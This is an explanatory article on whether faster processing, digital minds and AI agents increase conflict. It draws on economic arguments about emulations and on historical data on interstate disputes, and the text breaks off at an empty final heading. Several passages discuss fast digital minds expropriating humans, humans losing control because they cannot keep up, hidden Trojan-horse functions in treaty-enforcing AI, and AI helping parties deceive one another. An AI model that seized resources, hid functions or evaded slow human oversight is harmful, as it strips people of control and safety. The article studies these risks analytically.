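# Whether faster data processing causes more conflict, and how AI agents change competition

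## What do "faster processing" and "more conflict" mean?

The hypothesis that faster data processing causes more conflict means that the faster minds, machines and markets take in information and act on it, the more wars, disputes and crashes happen per year. Military historians, game theorists, economists who study automated trading and AI safety researchers have each examined part of it. Interest has grown as programs have taken over decisions that people used to make. Trading programs now react to prices within microseconds, and AI agents browse, buy and write software with little supervision.

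Neither "faster processing" nor "more conflict" has a single meaning, and the hypothesis can be true in one sense and false in another.

### Three kinds of speed

People may use "faster processing" to describe an improvement in any of three things, each of which can change without the others. The first is processing speed, which is how quickly a person, firm or machine turns incoming information into a decision. A clerk at an insurance office, for example, may need an hour or a minute to read a claim and decide it. The second is the number of decisions made in a given time. The office may settle 1,000 claims a year or 100,000, and it can reach the higher number by hiring more clerks who think no faster. The third is how quickly information arrives, since a claim may take a week by post or a second by email.

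Latency is the delay between an event and an agent's response to it. It includes the time for news to arrive, the time to decide and the time to act, so deciding faster helps little when news arrives slowly. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a study of the economics and risks of fast computation, Anders Sandberg (2019) points out that some of these parts can improve far more than others. Signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, while computers switch roughly 100,000 times more slowly than the limits of ordinary matter allow. A message sent through fibre from New York to London and back takes at least 53 milliseconds. A program that decides in a microsecond could make about 53,000 decisions in that time, and faster chips will increase that number.

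Adding more minds speeds up only tasks that can be split into parts and done at the same time. One processor needs about 1,000 steps to add up 1,000 numbers, but a large bank of processors can finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. Other tasks cannot be split this way because each step needs the result of the one before. Sandberg's example is computing the paths of three bodies that attract one another. Negotiation is mostly sequential too, since each offer depends on the response to the last.

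It also matters whether time means calendar time, which clocks measure, or subjective time, which a mind experiences. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human's would live 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. Subjective time comes up mainly in speculation about future minds that run on computers. Whether today's programs experience anything is an open question, but their operations and decisions can still be counted.

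### Conflict, competition and instability

A conflict is action by parties with opposed aims that uses up resources and leaves them worse off than an agreement they could have reached. For example, if two neighbours each spend $5,000 on lawyers in a dispute over a strip of land worth $2,000, even the winner ends up $3,000 poorer. Both would have been better off splitting the strip.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition. It defines conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a setting where the parties' aims overlap but are not identical. An outcome is on the frontier if nobody could gain without somebody else losing. This definition includes wars and lawsuits, but also fishermen gradually emptying a lake without any ill will toward each other. The narrower definition works better for counting conflicts because wars and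 lawsuits, unlike overfishing, usually have a start date.

Competition is rivalry for a prize under shared rules. For example, two bakeries on one street cut their prices to win customers, who get cheaper bread. Both bakers would earn more if they agreed to keep prices high, so their rivalry looks like a conflict if only their interests count. But the agreement would not make everyone better off once customers are counted too. Hammond and colleagues therefore treat it as a separate kind of failure, collusion, in which parties cooperate where others would want them to compete.

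A system is unstable when it amplifies small disturbances instead of damping them. A common cause is feedback combined with delay. For example, someone in a shower with a long pipe turns up the hot tap, feels no change, turns it further, gets scalded and turns it all the way back to cold. Instability does not require rivals, and a market crash can follow this pattern among traders who wish each other no harm. The hypothesis groups "wars, disputes and crashes" together, but a crash may not be a conflict, so evidence about crashes does not apply to wars without further argument.

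### The three claims

"More conflict" can mean that more conflicts start per year. It can also mean that more start per decision or per pair of parties, so each decision or relationship is more likely to lead to conflict. Or it can mean that conflicts escalate faster or do more damage, regardless of how many start.

A simple product connects the first two claims:

conflicts per year = pairs of parties × dealings per pair per year × chance that a dealing ends in conflict

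Faster processing most obviously raises the number of dealings. If fast machines also bring in new parties, the number of pairs can grow steeply, since *N* parties form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. A hundred parties form 4,950 pairs and 10,000 form almost 50 million, though most of those pairs will never deal with each other. The effect on the last factor, the chance of conflict, is much harder to predict. Hammond and colleagues think it could fall because AI systems could search for agreements that people miss, monitor compliance and mediate. They also warn that handing decisions to AI agents may sometimes make conflict break out faster and on a larger scale.

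The table uses only made-up numbers, for hypothetical firms that sign contracts and sometimes sue each other. It shows today's position and four changes to it.

| Case | Pairs of firms | Contracts per pair per year | Suits per calendar year | Suits per 100,000 contracts | Suits per 1,000 pairs per year | Cost of each suit | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $1 million | $10 million |
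| More firms | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | $1 million | $100 million |
| Faster contracts, cheap suits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Few, large contracts | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 5 | $1 million | $5 million |
| Safer contracts, ruinous suits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | $10 million | $50 million |

In the case with more firms, the courts receive ten times as many suits each year, but no contract or pair of firms is more likely to produce a suit, and each suit costs the same as before, so only the first claim is true. In the case with few, large contracts, each contract is two and a half times as likely to end in court, but the yearly number of suits halves. The second claim is then true per contract, and the first is false. In the last case, there are fewer suits by every measure but five times the damage.

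In the remaining case, where contracts are faster and suits are cheap, even the second claim depends on how risk is measured. The risk per contract stays the same, but the risk per pair of firms rises tenfold, while total damage halves. The number of lawsuits alone can't show whether firms have become more hostile or business has become safer.

The claim about escalation and damage also has two parts, the speed of a conflict and the damage it does. A dispute that software settles within an hour is fast and does little damage. A fast war might also end sooner, or it might do its worst damage before anyone could stop it.

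### Speed relative to what?

Sandberg uses "time compression" to mean a reduction in the time a computational task takes. He notes that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change, because people notice time mostly through how events change relative to one another. Speeding something up therefore means making more events of one kind happen for each event of another kind, or making an event come before something it used to follow.

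Processing can be faster relative to a rival or to an overseer. If two rival firms both halve the time they take to decide, neither gains a lead. A regulator who reviews the books every week can keep up with traders who act once a day, but will lose track of traders who act a thousand times a second. Sandberg calls this gap in speed between computation and those who have to control it a "cybernetic gap". He uses "ethical gap" for the distance between computation and the human world that sets its goals.

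Or the comparison may be with the physical world, where machines and armies still take time to move. Sandberg's example is an empire with a rebellious province. The empire cannot hold together if its army takes longer to arrive from the capital than the rebels take to dig in. Faster decisions at court help only if they get the army there in time, and faster decisions by the rebels would make that harder. Speed can therefore calm a system as well as upset it, because a regulator that becomes fast enough to follow what it regulates can keep it steady, while one that falls behind may lose control altogether.

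Counting conflicts per calendar year already involves a comparison of this kind, because it measures them against the Earth's orbit. If everything on Earth, including harvests and human lives, sped up tenfold together, ten times as many conflicts would start each year, but no one would find the world more violent. The yearly count matters to people because they would stay slow while something else got faster, and the argument from fast minds depends on that difference.

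Many of the reasons Sandberg lists for wanting speed involve no rival. A faster surgeon treats more patients. A weather forecast is useful if it takes hours to compute but worthless if it takes years. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shock wave reaches them only because detection, transmission and reaction together are quick enough. Speed sometimes gives control over timing, which matters to a bomb-disposal team that would rather choose when a device explodes. Sandberg also draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that the value of a discovery is only the value of having the answer sooner than it would otherwise have come.

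Competition is different because the value of speed depends on how fast others are. In an ordinary market, a firm buys speed until a little more would cost more than it brings in. That stopping point can disappear where the fastest firm takes nearly everything. Suppose two firms share a prize of $100, a faster system costs $30, and a firm that is faster than its rival takes the whole prize. If neither buys the system, each gets $50. If only one buys it, that firm clears $70 and its rival gets nothing. If both buy it, they split the prize and keep $20 each. Each firm does better by buying whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had bought. This fits the definition of a conflict between the two firms, although customers may gain from the quicker service.

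Sandberg adds that firms may overshoot even without such a prize, because they misjudge what speed is worth or plan for faster machines than they will get. His paper is conceptual, so it explains why races for speed can occur but doesn't measure how much they waste. He also describes a pressure to leave people out. The slowest participant sets the pace of an interaction, so the owners of fast systems have a reason to connect them mostly to other fast systems.

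### AI agents

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world without approval of each step. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and several agents that respond to one another form a multi-agent system. Researchers define agents differently. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) use four tests instead of a single definition. A system must work with little oversight, plan towards high-level goals, change its surroundings through tools, and adapt to new tasks. A high-frequency trading program, which reacts within milliseconds or microseconds, acts without anyone's approval but would fail the last test. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

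METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation group updates as new models appear, provides the usual measure of how long a task such an agent can handle. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the agent's running time, which is usually several times shorter than the expert's. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling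 roughly every 3.6 months. The same models still did worse than people on tasks that called for judgment. That matters for disputes because METR's tasks have mostly been well-specified technical problems, and disputes over borders or contracts rarely are.

A society can process data much faster than any of its members, as large groups of AI agents show. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, in groups that could communicate, solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. By the company's figures, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, this took about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) of output. The agents together wrote about 400,000 tokens a second, or about 40 each if all 10,000 worked throughout. At that pace, a single agent would have needed a century to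 write as much.

The number of agents only partly explains such feats. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents running an Anthropic model produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens of agents and a human researcher had taken 11 days. The larger team finished in about a ninth of the time because it produced roughly three times as much output per hour and its proof required only a third as much output. It also had a newer model and 47 lemmas from the earlier work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of team size.

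Early attempts at the first proof failed when the agents lost track of the state of the project. Hammond and colleagues would call this miscoordination, a failure among agents that share a goal, because all 1,000 of Martin's agents worked for one principal on one theorem. Conflict, as Hammond and colleagues define it, becomes possible when agents have different goals, as they will when they act for principals who want different things.

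## Why might a society of faster minds have more wars per year?

If societies go to war or collapse at a roughly steady rate in the time their members experience, a society of faster minds would do so more often per calendar year. The economist Robin Hanson makes a version of this argument in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of emulations, or "ems". An em is a program that copies a particular human brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he puts the typical em's speed at 1,000 times that of a human. In his scenario, wages fall to roughly the cost of running an em, so ems do all the work and humans live off their investments.

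Hanson hopes that humans could live like retirees in this world. Workers today don't kill pensioners and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because many pensioners are their relatives and friends. Ems might leave humans alone for the same reasons. But in chapter 27 he warns that this protection may last only as long as em civilisation stays stable. A typical em might live through a thousand years while a human lives through one, so ten thousand em years would pass in a human decade. Hanson finds it hard to promise stability over tens of thousands of em years. He expects the em era to last perhaps a year or two by human clocks, and does not claim to know what would follow.

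### Caplan's calculation

Bryan Caplan, another economist, put numbers on the danger in a critical review on the website Econlib (2016). Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity (seizing its property), he wrote, the chance in a single human year would be around 40 per cent. He treats each generation as a separate draw from the same lottery, so the chance of at least one seizure in *g* generations is

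1 − (1 − 0.005)^*g*

This reaches 40 per cent at about 100 generations. At 1,000 times human speed, a calendar year holds 100 generations only if each lasts ten subjective years, and human generations last about 25. It isn't clear what would count as a generation of ems, since Hanson expects most to be copies that exist for a few hours and the rest to work for perhaps a subjective century before retiring to a slower speed. The table applies Caplan's 0.5 per cent to three possible generation lengths.

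| Length of an em generation | Generations per calendar year | Chance of a seizure within one calendar year | Chance within ten calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 subjective years | 100 | 39% | 99% |
| 25 subjective years | 40 | 18% | 87% |
| 100 subjective years | 10 | 5% | 39% |

Longer generations delay the danger but don't remove it. It matters more whether every generation faces the same risk. Caplan suspects the risk would grow. In a summary of his views, also on Econlib (2016), he argues that ems would develop a separate identity and social ties within a few of their own generations. He adds that they would vastly outnumber a group of humans who owned most of the wealth and no longer contributed to the economy.

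The risk could also be lower than it first looked. Suppose ems are equally likely to build a stable society, which never seizes anything, or a fragile one with a 1 per cent risk of a seizure per generation. The first generation then faces a risk of 0.5 per cent, as in Caplan's example. After 1,000 generations, the chance that a seizure has happened is about 50 per cent, where Caplan's method would give 99 per cent. Running faster would make a seizure happen sooner in a fragile society, but it would not cause one in a stable society.

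Hanson replied that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he intended. He said that a "reasonable hope" was not a guarantee and that he could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. Caplan reprinted this reply, which did not dispute the arithmetic, on Econlib (2016) and asked whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why. Caplan himself doesn't expect the disaster. He thinks ems are extremely unlikely ever to exist, and that they would pose no serious threat if they did, because people would choose docile, hard-working humans to copy.

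### Upheavals on digital timescales

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of claims put forward "very tentatively", Bostrom and Shulman (2023) apply similar reasoning to digital minds in general. They argue that if wars, revolutions and expropriations continued "at historically typical intervals, but on digital rather than biological timescales", a human would have to survive an implausibly large number of upheavals to reach old age. They conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace" and equally lasting social and economic protections.

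Suppose a society living at human speed has an upheaval every 50 years. Someone who lives to 80 can expect one or two. If the same society ran 1,000 times faster, it would have 20 upheavals a year, or one about every 18 days, and a human who lived to 80 would have to live through 1,600 of them. Someone with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through each one with life and property intact would have about a 20 per cent chance of getting through them all. At 99 per cent, the chance would be about one in ten million.

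These figures describe what a slow bystander would see. A digital mind that lived for 80 subjective years in the same society would still see only one or two upheavals.

Slow people would also have less time to respond to each upheaval. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart (2024), compares this to driving, where even perfect brakes won't save a driver who has no time to react. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, and few countries could hold an election in 18 days, let alone write a new constitution. The paper also gives the counterargument that AI would probably speed up both the detection of risks and the response to them. How much that would help slow humans depends on whether those AIs were working for them.

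Dangers other than war could also arrive sooner. In an essay that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between dying from AI and dying soon afterwards from something else. He sees a good chance that AI and other technologies will speed up change so much that some other disaster follows soon in calendar time.

### From speed to conflicts per year

The figure of 20 upheavals a year is based on the assumption that everything leading up to an upheaval speeds up equally. As before, the yearly number of conflicts is the number of interactions per year multiplied by the chance that each one leads to conflict.

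Suppose two rival powers make 1,000 decisions a year that could set off an upheaval, such as whether to move troops or seize a ship. If each decision has a 1 in 50,000 chance of setting one off, the powers will have an upheaval every 50 years on average. If they decide 1,000 times as fast and nothing else changes, they will make a million such decisions a year and have an average of 20 upheavals a year.

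But troops have to travel and factories have to build weapons, however fast anyone thinks. Suppose that physical steps like these make up a tenth of the 50 years leading up to an upheaval. They will still take five years. The other 45 years shrink to about 16 days, so the time between upheavals becomes

50 × (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 5 years

In this case, thinking 1,000 times as fast makes upheavals only about ten times as frequent. Even with infinitely fast thinking, they would be at least five years apart.

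The chance of conflict per decision could also change. If it fell 1,000-fold while the number of decisions rose 1,000-fold, the number of conflicts per year would stay the same. With the physical delay included, decisions would rise only tenfold, so a tenfold fall would be enough to offset the rise.

| Case | Time between upheavals | Upheavals per calendar year | Upheavals in an 80-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
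| Human speed | 50 years | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 times faster | 18 days | 20 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 times faster, 1% of the lead-up physical | 6 to 7 months | 1.8 | 146 |
| 1,000 times faster, 10% of the lead-up physical | 5 years | 0.2 | 16 |
| 1,000 times faster, chance per decision 1,000 times lower | 50 years | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 times faster, 10% physical, chance per decision 10 times lower | 50 years | 0.02 | 1.6 |

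Raising the physical share from zero to just 1 per cent removes more than nine-tenths of the upheavals. Nobody knows what the share would be, but Hanson and Caplan's dispute about economic growth bears on it. Hanson assumes that the em economy would double every month. One of his reasons is that 3D printers can already print about half their own parts in three days, which suggests that manufacturing equipment could copy itself within weeks or months. If he is right, a country might arm itself for war in weeks.

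Caplan thinks such growth is impossible. He points to zoning rules, scarce natural resources and the slow humans who would have to step in wherever ems did a job badly. An economy that kept doubling would have to overcome new bottlenecks at an accelerating pace. Hanson answers that people could have made the same objection before farming and before industry, and growth sped up enormously both times. Those precedents show that growth can accelerate, but neither came close to monthly doubling, so physical delays could still keep growth below that rate.

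Some attacks might need little physical preparation. Bostrom and Shulman point out that in a mostly digital society, a cyberattack could capture robots and computers without destroying them. Massacring a human population ruins the conquered economy, but an attacker who replaces a population of digital minds can put their hardware to work immediately. Such attacks would be quick and more tempting, so both the number of dangerous interactions and the chance of conflict in each could rise. If victims also found it harder to tell who had attacked them, deterrence would weaken.

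But they don't expect constant fighting. Rivals may be more likely to try to outgrow each other than to immediately launch an attack that would bring them heavy losses. A power that far outgrew the others could then coerce them with few losses of its own. The number of wars might stay low even though the losers ended up powerless.

The chance of conflict per decision may also fall because fast decisions often repeat earlier ones. Someone who considers suing a neighbour over a fence once a year won't sue 365 times as often if they consider it every day, because the dispute hasn't changed. Faster decisions lead to proportionally more conflicts only if new causes of conflict, such as debts, inventions and changes of ruler, also arrive faster. They would in a society of ems, because its careers and politics would run on em time. In a human society that hands some decisions to fast programs, many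 causes of conflict would still arrive at the old pace.

AI could also make each decision safer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that better advice might stop rival states from overestimating their own strength and entering wars that do more damage than either expected. A neutral AI could also judge whether one side had broken a treaty, which might make agreements possible where breaches now have no clear standard. But they warn that AI could also help parties deceive each other and undermine existing agreements.

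### Would AI speed up the calendar?

Hanson assumes ems think much faster than humans. Applying the argument to AI systems in general requires a reason to think they would speed up history in a similar way.

Faster minds might increase the number of wars per year in much the same way that a longer year would. If people redefined a year as ten trips round the Sun, each year would contain ten times as many wars and ten times as much economic output, although nothing else would have changed. AI that thought 1,000 times as fast as people might have nearly the same effect. In the extreme case, as many events would happen in the 50 years after its arrival as in 50,000 years at the old pace. A catastrophe that seemed remote at the old pace could then happen within the lifetimes of people already born.

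But it is not clear what would make wars more frequent. The cause could be faster thought, faster economic growth or more good decisions per year, and there are objections to each.

Fast thought alone doesn't start wars, because people have to act on it. If a country's people thought 100 times as fast as anyone else but made only one decision each per century, they would have 10,000 subjective years to consider each decision, and the country would probably go to war less often than its neighbours. The frequency of war seems to depend more on how many decisions people make than on how much time they experience.

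Hanson's *The Age of Em* estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times human speed. Hardware that could run a billion ems at human speed could therefore run a million ems at 1,000 times human speed for about the same price. Either population would live a billion subjective years each calendar year. The two societies should fight about equally often if the number of wars depends on the total amount of thinking and deciding, but the faster one should fight far more often if it depends on how many generations pass. Hanson and Caplan base their reasoning on generations, which is why faster minds worry them more than additional ones.

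For today's AI, total processing is easier to measure than anything like subjective time. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* recommends comparing how much arithmetic machines and people can do. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 8 billion people perform about 8 × 10²⁴. AI systems that together performed far more would be thinking faster than humanity in one important sense, even if no single model thought faster than a person. OpenAI's 10,000 agents were fast mainly in this collective sense, since each wrote perhaps only ten times as fast as people talk.

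Faster thinking also tends to be worse thinking. At a given level of technology, larger models usually give better answers but take longer to produce them, and many models do better when they reason for longer. A company choosing an AI chief executive, or an army choosing an AI strategist, may prefer sound judgment to a quick reply. The AI systems that make the most important decisions might then end up running at ten or a hundred times human speed, even if much faster ones were available.

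AI agents might not favor slow, careful thought for long. Extra thought brings smaller and smaller improvements, so a very capable model might soon gain too little from more deliberation to justify the wait. An economy that doubled every few weeks would need designers and managers who could keep up with it. Rivalry might also push agents to think faster, since a careful strategist is of little use if the enemy has already acted. These arguments don't establish that agents would run at 1,000 times human speed, but they suggest that the balance will shift from quality toward speed as models improve.

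Economic growth and the number of decisions have both increased enormously as populations and economies have grown, yet wars do not seem to have become clearly more frequent. This is some evidence against the idea that more growth or more decisions would lead to more wars.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because very few decisions can start a war and those may not have sped up much. Output per person has risen perhaps ten- to thirtyfold, but a meeting of ministers takes about as long as it used to, and a large modern state has more people to consult. The rate of major strategic decisions might have tripled or fallen to a third. Many other things that affect war changed over the same period and could easily have hidden an effect of that size.

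Wars are also too rare for small changes in their frequency to stand out. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of wars grows with the number of strategic decisions raised to the power of 0.3. Tripling the decisions would increase wars by about 39 per cent, for example from 10 major wars in one century to 14 in the next. Chance could easily produce that difference. But under the same rule, a thousandfold increase in decisions would make wars eight times as frequent. A flat historical record therefore can't rule out a large effect from very fast AI, but it isn't evidence for one, since it fits an exponent of zero, meaning no effect, just as well.

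The comparison by calendar year is most convincing for a society where AI systems run nearly everything, including research, politics and the building of factories. It is much less convincing where people still hold the meetings and set the goals, because their pace limits how often the largest decisions come up.

### Treaty bots

Bostrom and Shulman propose making institutions so stable that even a very fast society would rarely break down, rather than slowing digital minds down. At 1,000 times human speed, an 80-year human life spans 80,000 subjective years. For a human to have a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the peace fail, failures would have to come only once in about 760,000 subjective years on average, compared with the roughly 5,000 years of recorded history.

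No human institution has come near that, but digital ones might last longer. Human guardians of a constitution die, and their successors may not share their commitments. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that engineers could instead build AI systems to enforce treaties, constitutions and laws permanently, and could make exact copies of the minds committed to this work. They call the ones that enforce treaties "treaty bots". Two states might, for example, renounce war and give a treaty bot the means to enforce the agreement on both. Because a bot could exercise judgment, it could also enforce terms too complex or subjective for an ordinary legal contract. Many of these tasks would require at least human-level general intelligence.

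Each side would have to trust the bot, and Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways to achieve this. The rivals could build it together, in a form transparent enough for both to understand. This fails if either side lacks the skill to spot a subtle vulnerability or a "Trojan horse", a hidden function that the other has slipped in. Alternatively, the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side could inspect it, so the less skilled side wouldn't need to find tricks in its rival's work. But this fails if the less skilled side can't design a capable enough bot.

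The two methods are therefore most likely to fail together when one side is far ahead in AI, which could easily happen in a fast-moving race. A government would find it easier to build an enforcement bot for internal use, because it could rely on people it already trusted.

Exact copying also has a weakness, because a flaw in one enforcer is shared by all of them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that attackers might exploit shared vulnerabilities to strike many digital targets at once, though they do not raise this as an objection to treaty bots. If a society relied on identical enforcers, failures might be very rare but enormous.

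Even a perfectly reliable treaty bot can only enforce an agreement the parties have already reached. Bostrom and Shulman think that AI will help more with enforcement than with bargaining. Better reasoning could remove some obstacles to a deal, but a party may still threaten to walk away or do damage to try to get a larger share. Treaty bots might discourage such tactics by making commitments credible, but Bostrom and Shulman do not expect them to eliminate bargaining problems. Territory is particularly difficult because nearly all the Solar System's resources lie in space, where existing property arrangements offer no stable framework, so rivals would need to agree on who owns what before a bot could protect it.

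A stable society might not be pleasant. Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that digital people could create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation that would be deeply unfamiliar to people today. Bostrom and Shulman note that tools for protecting minority rights could also preserve a tyranny. A despot with loyal AI enforcers would have less need to accommodate anyone else. Countries might even find it harder to keep the peace with each other if governments could reliably stop their own people from rebelling against a war.

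## Did conflict become more frequent as communication and the economy sped up?

If faster communication and economic growth make conflict more frequent, history should contain some sign of it. Until 1866, news took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by ship. A lasting telegraph cable then cut the delay to minutes, and telephones, radio and the internet later carried far more messages to far more people. The world economy also grew enormously. This history can show whether shorter delays and busier economies came with more wars, but it can't show what a society of ems would do, because human brains got no faster.

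The number of disputes between states rose. In *The Frequency of Wars*, Harrison and Wolf (2011) counted the pairs of countries that clashed in each year from 1870 to 2001. They used the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which grades events on a five-level scale from no military action to war. They counted everything from level three up, including displays of force such as closing a border or sending warships. On this measure, the number of disputes grew by about 2 per cent a year. The University of Warwick's *Wars steadily increase for over a century* (2011) gives averages of 6 a year between 1870 and 1913, 17 in the period of the two world wars, 31 in the Cold War and 36 in the 1990s. Leaving out every dispute that involved the United States hardly changes the trend.

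Disputes also tend to persist from one year to the next. When Harrison and Wolf allowed for this, their estimate of underlying growth fell to about 1 per cent a year, but the long-run rise is no smaller. In their equation, each year's growth is about 0.94 per cent plus 53 per cent of the previous year's growth, so growth settles at 0.94 ÷ (1 − 0.53), or 2 per cent a year.

### More countries, more pairs

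Much of the rise in disputes came from the increase in the number of countries. The world had 47 independent states in 1870 and 187 in 2001, after the breakup of the European empires and the Soviet Union. The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of states, so the number of pairs that could fight grew 16-fold while the number of disputes grew sixfold.

| | 1870–1913 | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
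| States | 47 (in 1870) | 187 (in 2001) |
| Pairs of states | 1,081 | 17,391 |
| Disputes per year | 6 | 36 |
| Disputes per 1,000 pairs per year | 5.6 | 2.1 |

The number of disputes per year therefore rose, but the number per pair of countries did not. The table compares only the two ends of the period. In Harrison and Wolf's yearly figures, the rate per pair swings widely and tends to rise until about 1950, then falls to the level of the 1870s and below, so there is no overall trend. Radio and the telephone spread during the rise, and satellites and the internet spread during the fall.

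The fall in the average rate of conflict per pair of states since 1950 may partly reflect the creation of new states. This added many pairs that are far apart and have little to fight about, which lowers the average even if no state becomes more peaceful.

Harrison and Wolf don't find the low rate per pair reassuring, because the number of states depends partly on war. Wars break up empires, and the new states often fight over their borders. Trade may also encourage new states to form, since a small country can prosper if it can sell to the whole world. A faster economy might therefore have led to more disputes by increasing the number of countries, even if it made no pair more likely to fight.

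### "Because we can"

Growth and trade ought to make countries less willing to fight, because they have more to lose. Harrison and Wolf accept this but argue that growth and trade also made countries more able to fight, and they use the phrase "Because we can" to sum up the rise in disputes.

Weapons became cheaper relative to the destruction they could cause, and governments learned to tax and borrow on a larger scale. English governments almost never raised more than 5 per cent of national income before 1642, but by the early twentieth century liberal democracies could spend half or more on a war. Trade also helped states sustain wars. Britain relied overwhelmingly on imported food, yet it fed its people through both world wars because its overseas trading network kept working. Russian and German cities went hungry in the First World War when peasants stopped selling them food.

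Trade with distant partners can also reduce what a country loses by quarrelling with a neighbour. Harrison and Wolf cite research by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, who estimated that globalisation between 1970 and 2000 raised the yearly chance of conflict between countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart from 3.7 to 4.5 per cent. More trade between two countries made them less likely to fight each other, but more trade with other countries had the opposite effect.

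This explanation is plausible, but Harrison and Wolf offer it as a historical narrative without testing it directly, and some of their own results fit it poorly. Countries with large economies start more than their share of disputes, but countries with high incomes per head do not. In a regression that controls for the number of states, greater openness to trade was associated with fewer disputes, although a further test showed that the model was incomplete. Harrison and Wolf mention communication technology only in passing, as one of several things that help a country keep trading during a war.

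### Disputes and wars

Few of the events in the dataset were wars. By the usual definition, a war between states kills at least 1,000 people in battle, but the dataset has no minimum number of deaths. Gleditsch and Pickering (2014), in *Wars are becoming less frequent*, point out that the dataset counts any seizure of a foreign vessel by a coastguard as a use of force. In May 1997, for example, Canada seized four American fishing boats after talks over salmon quotas broke down, and released them once the captains had paid a fine. Of the 1,553 disputes that reached the "use of force" level, only about 20 per cent involved any recorded deaths.

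When Gleditsch and Pickering counted only wars, the rise disappeared. A straight line fitted to the yearly number of wars slopes slightly downward, but the slope is not statistically significant. A better-fitting curve rises until the second half of the nineteenth century, falls, has a smaller peak around the decolonisation of the 1960s, and then drops to a record low after the Cold War. Their data contain no wars between states from 2004 to 2010. International crises that carried a heightened risk of war also became rarer between 1918 and 2007.

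Some researchers suspect that the apparent rise in minor disputes comes largely from better news coverage. A border incident that would have gone unrecorded in 1880 could easily have been reported by a newspaper in 1995 and then added to a dataset. This is a particular problem for studies of the effects of speed, because faster communication could increase the number of known conflicts without causing any.

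Harrison and Wolf (2012), in a reply also called *The Frequency of Wars*, conceded that "conflict" or "dispute" would have been more precise than "war", since only 107 of the events were wars. But they defended the trend. Of the descriptions of uses of force from 1992 to 2001, 30 per cent mention fish or boats, while two-thirds contain words such as "troop", "attack" or "bomb". An event with no deaths recorded in the dataset could still be grave, as Germany's occupation of Czechoslovakia was.

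They also responded to the objection about news coverage. If early records had missed mainly minor disputes, those disputes should make up a small share of the nineteenth-century total, but their share was higher in the late nineteenth century than in the 1990s. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because the true share could have been higher still, and early records could also have missed serious disputes in remote places.

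Both sides accept that the risk for a given pair has fallen since the middle of the twentieth century, and that a smaller proportion of disputes now turn into full-scale wars. They differ over how much comfort to take from this. Harrison and Wolf estimate that in the 1990s a pair with at least one non-democracy had about a 0.3 per cent chance of a dispute each year. If one more non-democracy joined a world of 187 states, it would belong to 187 such pairs. Its chance of at least one dispute within a year would be

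1 − (1 − 0.003)^187 ≈ 43 per cent

The calculation treats neighbours the same as countries on opposite sides of the world, but it shows how a tiny risk for each pair of countries can add up to a large risk for each country.

### The record since 2001

Conflicts between states have since become more common again. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a June release of figures from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, reports 65 armed conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, including eight between states. Both numbers are the highest since the series began in 1946. Thirteen of the 65, the most since 1992, were wars, meaning that they killed at least 1,000 people in battle that year.

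Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025, according to Uppsala University and Rustad (2026) in *Conflict trends*. The total number of conflicts with a state on at least one side rose more slowly, from 59 in 2023 to 61 in 2024, according to Davies, Pettersson and colleagues in *Organized violence 1989-2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims*.

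These figures are weak evidence about the effect of speed. They count every conflict active in a year, including those that started earlier, so the war between Russia and Ukraine adds to the total every year it continues. The number of conflicts between states is also so small that a few border clashes can double it, and Rustad notes that several dormant border disputes turned violent.

The timing doesn't fit either. Communication didn't become four times faster between 2023 and 2025. It did improve greatly between 2004 and 2010, as mobile phones spread around the world, but Gleditsch and Pickering found no wars between states in those years.

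### Telegrams and slow ships

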